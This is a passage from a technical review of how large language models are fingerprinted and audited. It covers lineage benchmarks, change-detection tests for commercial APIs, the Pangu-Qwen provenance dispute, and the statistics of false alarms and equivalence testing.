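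| TinyLlama-1.1B | 22 | 2,048 | 32,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32,000 |

If every derivative keeps its parent's layer count, a test that flags any pair with equal layer counts will flag all 279 positives and 260 of the 1,658 negatives. Those negatives are all pairs among Llama 3.1, Mistral and Llama 2. The test's AUC is 0.92, higher than that of any method in the table except HuRef and PDF. The three lineages also have the same width, but vocabulary size separates them. Developers sometimes add a few tokens when they fine-tune a model, so the test should look for the nearest vocabulary size, not an exact match. Under these assumptions, layer count, width and vocabulary size together separate all seven lineages perfectly.

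Anyone who can download a model's weights can also read its depth and width in the configuration file. The near-perfect overall scores of HuRef and PDF on LeaFBench therefore don't show that the weights reveal anything the file doesn't. The best evidence for the two methods comes from the three lineages with the same depth and width, where both have an AUC of 1.000 for every reference model. The answer-based methods can't use the configuration shortcut, because a chatbot's replies don't reveal how many layers it has, so the shortcut has no bearing on their low scores.

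### ZeroPrint's small gain

The same group, joined by new co-authors, soon tried to improve on the answer-based scores. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, argue that a model's answers lose information about its weights, and that the way its answers change when the question changes keeps more of it. Their method, ZeroPrint, takes two code-completion tasks and makes four variants of each by swapping some words for similar ones. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for 200 queries, and converts prompts and answers into lists of numbers. If Δx is the change in the prompt and Δy is the resulting change in the average answer, ZeroPrint looks for a matrix J such that

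Δy ≈ J Δx.

It averages the matrices for the two tasks and compares the result with the reference model's.

On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 and a TPR of 36.6% at 1% FPR. TRAP's AUC was 0.712, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. ZeroPrint's score may be modest partly because it estimates J, which has 768 × 768 (about 590,000) entries, from four variants per task. With 14 variants per task, which takes 600 queries, its AUC rose to 0.778.

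### Stemma and the Qwen negatives

Zhang and colleagues made the negative pairs harder. Their benchmark has seven groups of eight public models, and three of the groups descend from Alibaba models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. These three models have similar architectures and training recipes but separate origins. The benchmark compares each of 14 reference models with the 55 other models, which gives 98 positive and 672 negative pairs. In 96 of the negative pairs, both models come from Qwen groups.

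Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues don't score the Qwen negatives separately, but the totals limit how badly Stemma can have done on them. A 1% cap on 672 negatives allows six false positives. Even if all six were among the 96 Qwen pairs, the false positive rate there would be only 6.3%. The AUC on those pairs could be as low as 0.77 if they accounted for the entire gap between Stemma's overall AUC and a perfect score.

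Most of Stemma's success comes from its choice of questions. With 40 random questions, it found 14.3% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. Using only questions that the reference model gets wrong raised this to 43.9%, which is the same idea behind the misclassified-input test. Dropping mistakes that were unstable or widely shared raised it to 67.4%, and ranking the remaining questions raised it to 87.8%.

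The four competing methods had low AUCs, between 0.52 and 0.67, partly because of the prompt format. A pretrained model continues plain text, while a chat model takes each message inside a template, often with a default instruction in front. Zhang and colleagues used each model's normal format, so a pretrained reference and its chat derivative received different text.

Model Provenance Testing (MPT) gives two models the same 5,000 prompts and counts how often they continue with the same token. When every model received plain text, MPT's score rose from 0.556 to 0.988, above Stemma's 0.965. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, MPT found 81.6% of derivatives, while Stemma found 89.8%. A simple test therefore nearly solves this benchmark, including the Qwen negatives, if the tester controls the prompt format, which customers of a chat service usually don't.

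### LLMPrint's larger collection

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested far more suspects: 463 models with further training and 230 quantized ones, all derived from five foundation models. Its method, LLMPrint, finds 300 prompts that make the reference model slightly prefer one word over another, such as the first word of a random pair. It then counts how many of these preferences the suspect shares. The threshold for a match is the average score of a separate set of unrelated models plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

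LLMPrint used only the models' answers and found 87% to 96% of the further-trained derivatives, depending on the foundation model, and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The derivatives it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For Mistral, the missed models scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests.

The negatives are derivatives of the other four foundation models, so few of them closely resemble the reference. Different families also split text into tokens differently, and a test might detect that instead of ancestry. Hu and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the experiment for Llama and Mistral using only words that are a single token in both vocabularies. The false positive rate stayed at or near zero.

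Older methods did worse in these tests than their AUCs on LeaFBench might suggest. With Llama-3-8B as the reference, TRAP flagged 60% of the further-trained derivatives but also 50% of the unrelated models. LLMmap flagged 33% of the quantized derivatives and 56% of the unrelated quantized models, which is worse than guessing.

LLMPrint did badly when Zhang and colleagues tested it, with an AUC of 0.516. They had cut it down to 100 word pairs and a fifth of the usual search steps because they estimated that the full version would take more than 240 GPU-days across their experiments. The low score may therefore be due more to the smaller search than to the harder benchmark.

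### The same methods on newer benchmarks

Two papers from later in 2026 report much higher scores using only the models' answers. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) alter multiple-choice questions until the reference model switches to an answer to which it had given a low probability, then check whether the suspect model gives the same answer. The average AUC over four model families was 0.986, with perfect scores on three.

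In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) let the suspect model write freely and calculate how probable its text is according to the reference model and three unrelated models. Their method, TOPF, had AUCs from 0.822 to 1.000 on six reference models. For the three that reason at length before answering, they also tried a baseline that uses only the reference model's probabilities. On one of these, a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the baseline had a higher AUC than TOPF, 0.965 against 0.946. But with false alarms capped at 3%, the baseline found 72% of derivatives and TOPF found 93%.

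Each group built its own collection of pairs, and the AUCs of older methods differ widely between them.

| Pairs | LLMmap | TRAP | ZeroPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeaFBench | 0.632 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
| Zhang and colleagues, normal prompt formats | 0.665 | Not tested | 0.617 |
| Zhang and colleagues, plain text only | 0.652 | Not tested | 0.807 |
| Yang, Liang and colleagues, by reference model | 0.507 to 0.924 | 0.779 to 0.875 | 0.685 to 0.832 |
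| Wu and colleagues | Not tested | 0.793 | 0.913 |

ZeroPrint's AUC ranges from 0.617 to 0.913, a much larger difference than its gap with TRAP on LeaFBench. The choice of reference models explains some of this variation. In Zhang and colleagues' normal-format tests, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.775 for instruction-tuned references and 0.535 for pretrained ones. Yang, Liang and colleagues used no plain pretrained models as references, which makes their task easier for methods like ZeroPrint. AUCs from different collections, such as 0.986 on one and 0.967 on another, therefore can't be used to rank methods.

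### Reading weights without the whole file

For models that anyone can download, Bin Adil and Aamir built a public tool, modelDNA, which reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples weights from the same positions in every model and combines four kinds of comparison, including the layer-by-layer curves of PDF, into a probability that one model descends from another. Before combining them, it runs a configuration check and does not match models whose layer counts differ.

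LineageBench takes its labels from the model publishers' documentation. It has 13 positive pairs and 107 negative ones, and modelDNA separated them perfectly. Even with no false alarms in 107 negative pairs, modelDNA's actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.8% at the 95% confidence level.

The negatives, which Bin Adil and Aamir call hard, all pair models from different families. They left out wrong parents from the right family. For example, the chat model Zephyr descends from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, and they didn't count version 0.3 as a negative because the two versions are related. This is a fair way to label pairs, but it removes the cases in which a tool is most likely to name the wrong parent.

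The tool can also estimate how much of a merged model comes from each parent, which a yes-or-no label can't express. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. Let y be the sampled weights of the merged model, x₀ those of the foundation model the parents share, and xᵢ those of parent i. The tool finds the proportions βᵢ that best fit

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀).

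Subtracting x₀ matters because the parents are almost identical, and only their small differences from the shared ancestor distinguish them. The creator of Monarch-7B had published its parents' proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the tool needs a list of candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

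### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the paper that introduced PDF. It argued, based on a fingerprint, that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

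The main evidence came from PDF, which takes the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer to give one curve per model, then calculates how closely the two curves move together. The correlation for Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. Bin Adil and Aamir give a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* also found very similar curves in the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network, where two Qwen models used for comparison had clearly different curves. Critics also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

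Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reported that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It also reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub. Huawei responded to the point about the copyright notice by saying it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported.

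The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which it didn't deny, but not that it reused weights. Huawei's statements don't explain why the curves match. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* notes that Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, and suggests that Huawei may have replaced part of the vocabulary with random starting values. That is possible, but the accusation needs this extra assumption to account for the different tokenizers, which otherwise count against it.

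How much the correlation proves depends on how often PDF matches unrelated models, which other researchers have tested. On LeaFBench, PDF found 99.2% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). Yang, Liang and colleagues got lower AUCs, from 0.841 to 0.954, apparently because PDF missed some derivatives and not because it matched unrelated models. It found 83% to 92% of derivatives at 3% FPR, and its partial AUCs are what they would be if it had found all of these before its first false match.

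These results support the accusers, but neither collection tests a case like the disputed one. No other lineage in LeaFBench has 48 layers, as Qwen2.5-14B does, and neither group lists upcycling among its modifications. The most useful negative example would be a model that another company trained from scratch with a similar depth and recipe. Unrelated models already correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, probably because weights tend to change with depth in similar ways whoever trains the model. A similar recipe might raise the correlation further, but nobody has measured by how much.

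*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* calls the chance of an independent match in the feed-forward layers "extremely low", but it compares only one pair of Qwen models there, which is too few to estimate a small probability. Shao and colleagues mention a second study that used a different method, MDIR, and pointed to Qwen 2.5 as the origin of a well-known mixture-of-experts model. MDIR compares the weight matrices themselves and calculates how likely their similarity would be by chance, so its result is stronger support than another correlation between curves would be.

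Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. Copies of Pangu saved early in its training would be more direct evidence than any fingerprint of the finished model. If Huawei started from random weights, the earliest copies should not resemble Qwen.

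## Benchmarks for detecting small changes

A change test, unlike a lineage test, should flag even a lightly fine-tuned or quantized copy. The only negative cases in a benchmark for change tests are therefore comparisons of the reference model with itself.

This avoids having to choose unrelated models, which is the main difficulty of lineage benchmarks. But the score depends on the size of the changes. Almost any test would detect that a provider had replaced Llama with Gemma, but none would detect a change to the last decimal place of a single weight. One solution is to apply each modification at a range of sizes and report the smallest that a test reliably detects.

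### The variants in TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange with graded changes because they knew of no earlier benchmark that had them. They made 58 variants of each of five open models, 290 in all. The models come from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Llama and OLMo families and have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each kind of change, the size of the change doubles from one variant to the next.

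| Change | Smallest | Largest | Variants per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1/1,024 of the weights | All | 11 |
| Pruning random weights | 1/1,024 of the weights | All | 11 |
| Adding random noise to every weight | Standard deviation 1/32,768 | Standard deviation 1 | 16 |

Each fine-tuning step uses one real conversation between a user and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose these conversations because they resemble what chat models already produce, which makes the resulting change hard to detect.

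Each test was run 1,000 times on every variant and 1,000 times on every original model compared with itself. Each comparison used ten answers per prompt from each side.

Chauvin and colleagues say a provider might quantize a model or change its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), but TinyChange includes neither change.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probability tracking sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because the server processes requests in batches and may send them to different GPUs. A tester therefore can't detect a change in the model just by checking whether two replies are equal.

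Instead, the tester collects several replies on each side and averages the log-probability of each token. If aᵢ is the average for token i on one side, bᵢ is the average on the other, and n is the number of tokens seen, the statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four replies a day:

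| Reply | Token A, Monday | Token A, Tuesday | Token B, Monday | Token B, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.57 | −1.20 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.60 | −1.17 | −1.08 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −1.22 | −1.11 |
| 4 | −0.53 | −0.57 | −1.21 | −1.11 |
| Average | −0.51 | −0.58 | −1.20 | −1.10 |

The averages differ by 0.07 for token A and 0.10 for token B, so S is 0.085. The tester uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this. The test pools the eight replies, splits them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recomputes S for each split. Only two of the 70 splits give an S as large as 0.085: the real one and the same one with the groups swapped. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so the tester would report a change at the 5% level. With three replies a day, there would be only 20 splits, and the p-value could never fall below 0.10.

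### The two competing tests

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two tests that use only text. One is Model Equality Testing (MET), by Gao and colleagues, which had an AUC of only 0.654 as a lineage test on LeaFBench. The tester sends 25 prompts, each with a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and collects answers of up to 50 tokens. MET counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and uses the average counts to calculate a distance between two models. If two answers from the same model match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different models match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The expected distance between identical models is zero.

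Gao and colleagues measured MET's power, the share of changes it detects at a 5% false-alarm rate. With ten answers per prompt, its median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. MET detected every swap between models from different families, but only about 75% of swaps between some Llama models.

The other competing method uses 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from MMLU. For each question, the tester computes how often each model answers correctly, then averages the absolute differences between the models' rates. This is close to what a customer without special tools might do.

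| Test | Overall AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year | Smallest pruned share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 | 1/1,024 or less |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 | 1/16 |
| MET | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 | 1/2 |

Pruning counts as detected here if the AUC is at least 0.9. Log-probability tracking met this threshold at the smallest pruned share in the benchmark, so it may be able to detect even smaller shares.

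The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and hourly sampling. They correspond to one answer per prompt each hour, so the ten answers a test needs from each side of the comparison take many hours to collect. Collecting all 20 answers again every hour would cost 20 times as much, but log-probability tracking would still cost less than $3 a year.

### Reading the ranking

The plain algebra questions beat MET, which Gao and colleagues designed to detect changes. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, probably explains much of this. Chauvin and colleagues ran MET at temperature 1, as in the original MET paper, and the algebra questions at 0.1. At temperature 1, even an unchanged model gives varied answers, which makes a small change hard to detect. In a later comparison by largely the same team, MET at temperature 0 did better than the algebra questions.

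However, Gao and colleagues used temperature 1 because many customers use models at that setting, and because a test at temperature 0, which checks only the most likely words, could miss a mistake in how a provider implemented random sampling.

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely, partly because the benchmark has only five models. The higher overall AUC of log-probability tracking is therefore weaker evidence in its favor than its pruning results and lower cost.

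As with SACBench, the researchers who built TinyChange also developed the method that performs best on it. Their method uses only the first token of an answer, which fine-tuning, pruning and noise usually affect. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten a model's answers without affecting the first token, but they consider such changes rare, and TinyChange doesn't include them. The method also needs log-probabilities, which most services don't return. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which blocks one-token requests there.

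LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three tests. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little it moved the weights. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved them a total distance of 0.000014, about as far as one step of full fine-tuning (0.000013).

LoRA variants are not always hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA variants with a learning rate 100 times higher and detected changes within the first pass through 500 examples. TinyChange's LoRA variants seem to be hard to detect mainly because they are so close to the original.

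### A test with one request per prompt

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test for providers who try to hide a substitution. Such a provider might recognise a test that repeats unusual prompts and send those requests to the genuine model. The rank-based test therefore sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from ordinary conversations. However, the tester must be able to run the genuine model locally, which limits the test to open models.

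The test has four steps:

1. Send 100 different prompts to the service, one time each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local reference model.
3. Score every answer by how unlikely its words are according to the reference. For each token, take its position in the reference's list of candidates, with the most likely token first, and average the logarithms of these positions.
4. For each prompt, find the share of the reference's answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

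If the service runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference's answers. The 100 shares should then be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) checks whether they are.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers who send only some requests to a quantized model. They measured power as that fraction rose from 0 to 1 and reported the area under the resulting curve. A test that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05.

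| Quantized model | Rank-based test | MET |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better on 4-bit models, but both tests missed most 8-bit substitutions and did no better than chance on Gemma. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against 8-bit models, but they used 250 answers instead of 100, longer answers and a higher temperature. In their tests, the service also always ran the altered model.

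A text-based test can react to a trivial difference in output. One such test, MET, flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's commercial service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MET's rate fell to 21%.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

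*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a test that gets much of the sensitivity of log-probabilities from text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

A model gives each candidate token a score. When only two candidates matter, the probability of the first is

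1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)),

where g is its lead over the second and T is the temperature. Suppose the two are tied, so each has a probability of 50%, and a small modification gives the first a lead of 0.02. At temperature 1, its probability rises to 50.5%, and a tester would need thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to practically 100%. The second answer disappears, which a handful of requests can reveal. If one token is already clearly ahead, a low temperature has the opposite effect, because the model gives the same answer before and after the modification.

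Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations on the server make near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the tester sends each short prompt three times at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts that produce different answers, called border inputs. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input among the roughly 2,000 prompts tried.

The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later sends each input three more times. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues measure how far the proportions of the answers have moved between the two rounds and average this over the five inputs. A simpler rule would report a change whenever an answer from the first round is missing from the second, but it would raise too many false alarms. Even if the model hasn't changed, three answers to an input with two equally likely answers will all be the same a quarter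 of the time. With five such inputs, the simpler rule would raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of checks. Averaging reduces this problem because an unchanged model would give three identical answers to all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

The evaluation of B3IT used an extended TinyChange, with nine models, up to 4,096 fine-tuning steps and much smaller amounts of pruning and noise. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. MET at temperature 0 reached 0.61 at the same price, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. After a single step of full fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Log-probability tracking was still slightly better overall on the endpoints that allow it.

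### Recognising a model's settings

Chauvin's two tests detect that something has changed, but not what. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the exact configuration, including the temperature, system prompt and quantization. It is intended for regulators, who may have approved a model under one configuration and want to check that the provider still uses it.

FLIPS asks the model for a random sequence that uses only two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts it to zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and each configuration deviates from randomness differently. FLIPS computes 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for random-number generators, and a trained classifier uses them to match the sequence to a known configuration.

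The benchmark has 237 configurations of 25 models. With 32 requests, FLIPS identified the correct configuration 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for an adapted version of LLMmap. At temperature 1 with no system prompt, FLIPS identified 87% of 4-bit models but only 61% of those with 8-bit weights. Zhu and colleagues also found that 8-bit rounding is harder to detect.

FLIPS is much weaker on configurations that nobody has recorded, and a modified model is often one of these. When Richardeau and colleagues left 10% of the configurations out of the records, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from the omitted configurations as new. Only 23% of its flags were correct, which is still 2.4 times better than flagging at random. In 91% of cases, the recorded configuration that FLIPS ranked closest differed from the new one in a single respect, such as the system prompt.

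A change of settings can also trigger tests meant to detect a substituted model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits resellers by repeatedly asking the model to make five simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, for 250 requests in all. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it also rejected some genuine models after a minor change of settings.

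### Watching commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour, they compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to get the published weights. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none.

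Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because there is no record of actual changes to compare them with. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about the earlier ones. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. In one case, on the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial tokenizer change rather than a new model.

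The count may also leave out many small changes. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, but the worked example was significant in a single test with an S of only 0.085. The method's sensitivity on TinyChange therefore doesn't carry over to the monitoring.

One change that B3IT found has better confirmation. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight changes that lasted at least four days. One was on an endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and according to Together AI's public changelog, the company had begun redirecting requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B. This confirms that the test can detect a real model replacement on a commercial service, but not that it can detect modifications there as small as those in TinyChange.

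### False alarms under repeated testing

The strict rule for the 189 endpoints was necessary because there were so many tests. A tester who checks an unchanged endpoint every hour at the 5% level should expect 438 false alarms over the 8,760 hours in a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored their endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so the same rule would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. The alarms would come in clusters, since tests an hour apart share most of their replies, but this doesn't reduce the expected total.

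The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues did this when they tested the same endpoint with three sets of prompts. A year of hourly testing involves 8,760 tests, so keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% would require a significance level of 0.05/8,760, or about 1 in 175,000, for each test. A permutation test with ten replies on each side can't reach that level. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 replies into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 1 in 92,000.

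TinyChange can't confirm such a strict threshold either, because it has only 1,000 comparisons of each model with itself. Even if none of them exceeded the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 26 false alarms a year. AUC doesn't show this problem because it averages over all thresholds.

A rule of 12 standard deviations would practically never raise a false alarm if S followed a normal distribution, but S may have occasional extreme values. Without any assumption about the shape of its distribution, we can only guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(1 + 12²), or 0.7%, which allows up to 60 false alarms a year. Also requiring S to exceed 1.0 presumably removes most of these, but it does so by ignoring small changes.

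Even a single test can also raise false alarms more often than the 5% level implies. When Zhu and colleagues moved an unchanged Llama model from one type of GPU to another, MET flagged it in 14% of trials and the rank-based test in 9%.

Statisticians have developed methods for monitoring data that arrive continuously. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as computing a running score and raising an alarm the first time it passes a threshold, which the tester chooses to limit false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) checked whether language models that grade other models' answers had themselves changed. When Li repeated a conventional test at the 5% level with every new grade, instead of using a sequential method, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed.

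In Li's alternative, the tester bets repeatedly against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with a wealth of 1, and each new observation multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the claim is true. For example, the factor might be 1.2 when a grade is below its usual average and 0.8 when it is above, with both equally likely. If nothing changes, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the tester looks. If the grades fall, the wealth tends to grow, and 17 low grades in a row would take it from 1 to above 20. With a version of this method, Li detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

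The guarantee holds only if the usual average is correct. Li could measure it exactly by having the original grader score a fixed set of answers before monitoring began. An outside customer has to estimate it from a limited number of replies, and a different GPU or a busier server may shift the average. The bets would then slowly accumulate evidence of a change, even though the provider had not changed the model.

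## What a match says about whether a model is unchanged

A match doesn't by itself show that a model is unchanged, even if the fingerprint detects nearly 100% of copies on its benchmark. Suppose a company approves a rented model in January, and in June an auditor uses such a fingerprint to check whether the provider still serves the same model. The June model could match the January record even if the provider has changed it.

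A match doesn't show that a model is unchanged, because the benchmark also counts matches with modified models as correct. Godinot and colleagues tested four published methods, and all four detected every identical copy and every quantized one. An auditor should therefore expect a match whether or not the provider has quantized the model.

This mistake is easy to make because of how researchers define the task. Godinot and colleagues' formal definition requires a test to clear any suspect model that differs from the reference, but they also want the test to flag slightly modified copies. No test can do both for a quantized copy, which differs from the reference but is also a slightly modified copy of it. Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to detect changes, say fingerprinting has the opposite aim.

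### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match favours one possibility over another. It is the probability of a match under the first possibility divided by the probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a match. An unchanged model and a quantized one both match with probability 1, so the ratio is 1 and a match leaves the odds between them as they were.

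Suppose that before the test, the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is unchanged, a 15% chance that the provider has quantized it, and a 5% chance that the provider has replaced it with an unrelated model. The fingerprint matches all unchanged and quantized copies and wrongly matches 5% of unrelated models.

| Possibility | Before the test | Probability of a match | Product | After a match |
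|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 1 | 0.8000 | 84.0% |
| Quantized | 15% | 1 | 0.1500 | 15.7% |
| Unrelated | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.3% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.9525. The match has almost ruled out replacement by an unrelated model, which is a real risk with rented models. The odds that the model is unchanged rather than quantized are still 16 to 3, as they were before the test.

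The same holds for any modification that the test is built to ignore, such as light fine-tuning. A less reliable lineage test gives slightly more information about whether a model is unchanged. If it misses 9% of pruned copies, a match is 1/0.91, or about 1.1, times as likely for an unchanged model as for a pruned one.

How strongly a match counts as evidence against replacement also depends on the unrelated models in the benchmark. If any replacement would be so similar to the original that the test wrongly matches it half the time, a match lowers the probability of replacement only from 5% to 2.6%.

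Experiments with language models show the same insensitivity to quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four language models from that of their 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

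*AEX* (2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models and appear in 187 research papers. Some services were consistent with the model they claimed to offer but still didn't behave like the official service.

The score behind a match can contain more information than the verdict, so an auditor who records only "match" can lose evidence about whether the model is unchanged. If quantization changes the answers to 5% of the queries, a quantized copy would agree with the reference on all 100 queries only 0.6% of the time. Perfect agreement would then favour an unchanged model over a quantized one by about 170 to 1. If quantization changes only 0.1% of the answers, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1.

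### When a change test finds nothing

The auditor could run a change test instead. How much a result of "no change" proves depends on the test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real change. The next table starts from the same 80%, 15% and 5%, and assumes that the test falsely reports a change for 5% of unchanged models and always detects an unrelated model.

| Power against quantization | Unchanged, after "no change detected" | Quantized, after "no change detected" |
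|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| 77.4% | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the test flags quantized models no more often than unchanged ones, so its result, like the lineage match, gives no evidence about whether a model was quantized. Zhu and colleagues measured power close to this level on 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The third row uses the median power that Gao and colleagues reported across several kinds of change.

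Failing to reject the hypothesis that two models are equal doesn't establish that they are equal, because a tester can nearly always get "no change detected" by sending too few queries.

Sending more queries doesn't reveal every change either. Gao and colleagues point out that their distance, which is based on counting the positions where two answers have the same token, can be zero for models that differ. Suppose the reference answers "buy low" half the time and "sell high" half the time, while the altered model answers "buy high" or "sell low" equally often. The advice is now the opposite, but each word is as common in each position as before, so the distance is zero.

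### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and assumes that the real difference is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out. It fails if the tester sends too few queries, so a careless tester can't pass a model by collecting little evidence.

Suppose a customer can accept a difference of up to two percentage points in accuracy. On 1,000 questions, the reference scores 80.0% and the service scores 79.5%. The difference is far from statistically significant in an ordinary test. But its 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.5, which extends beyond the two-point margin, so the customer can't call the models equivalent.

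With the same scores on 10,000 questions, the interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.4. It now lies inside the margin, and the service passes. (The calculation treats the two scores as independent. Checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the margin is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, the usual method.)

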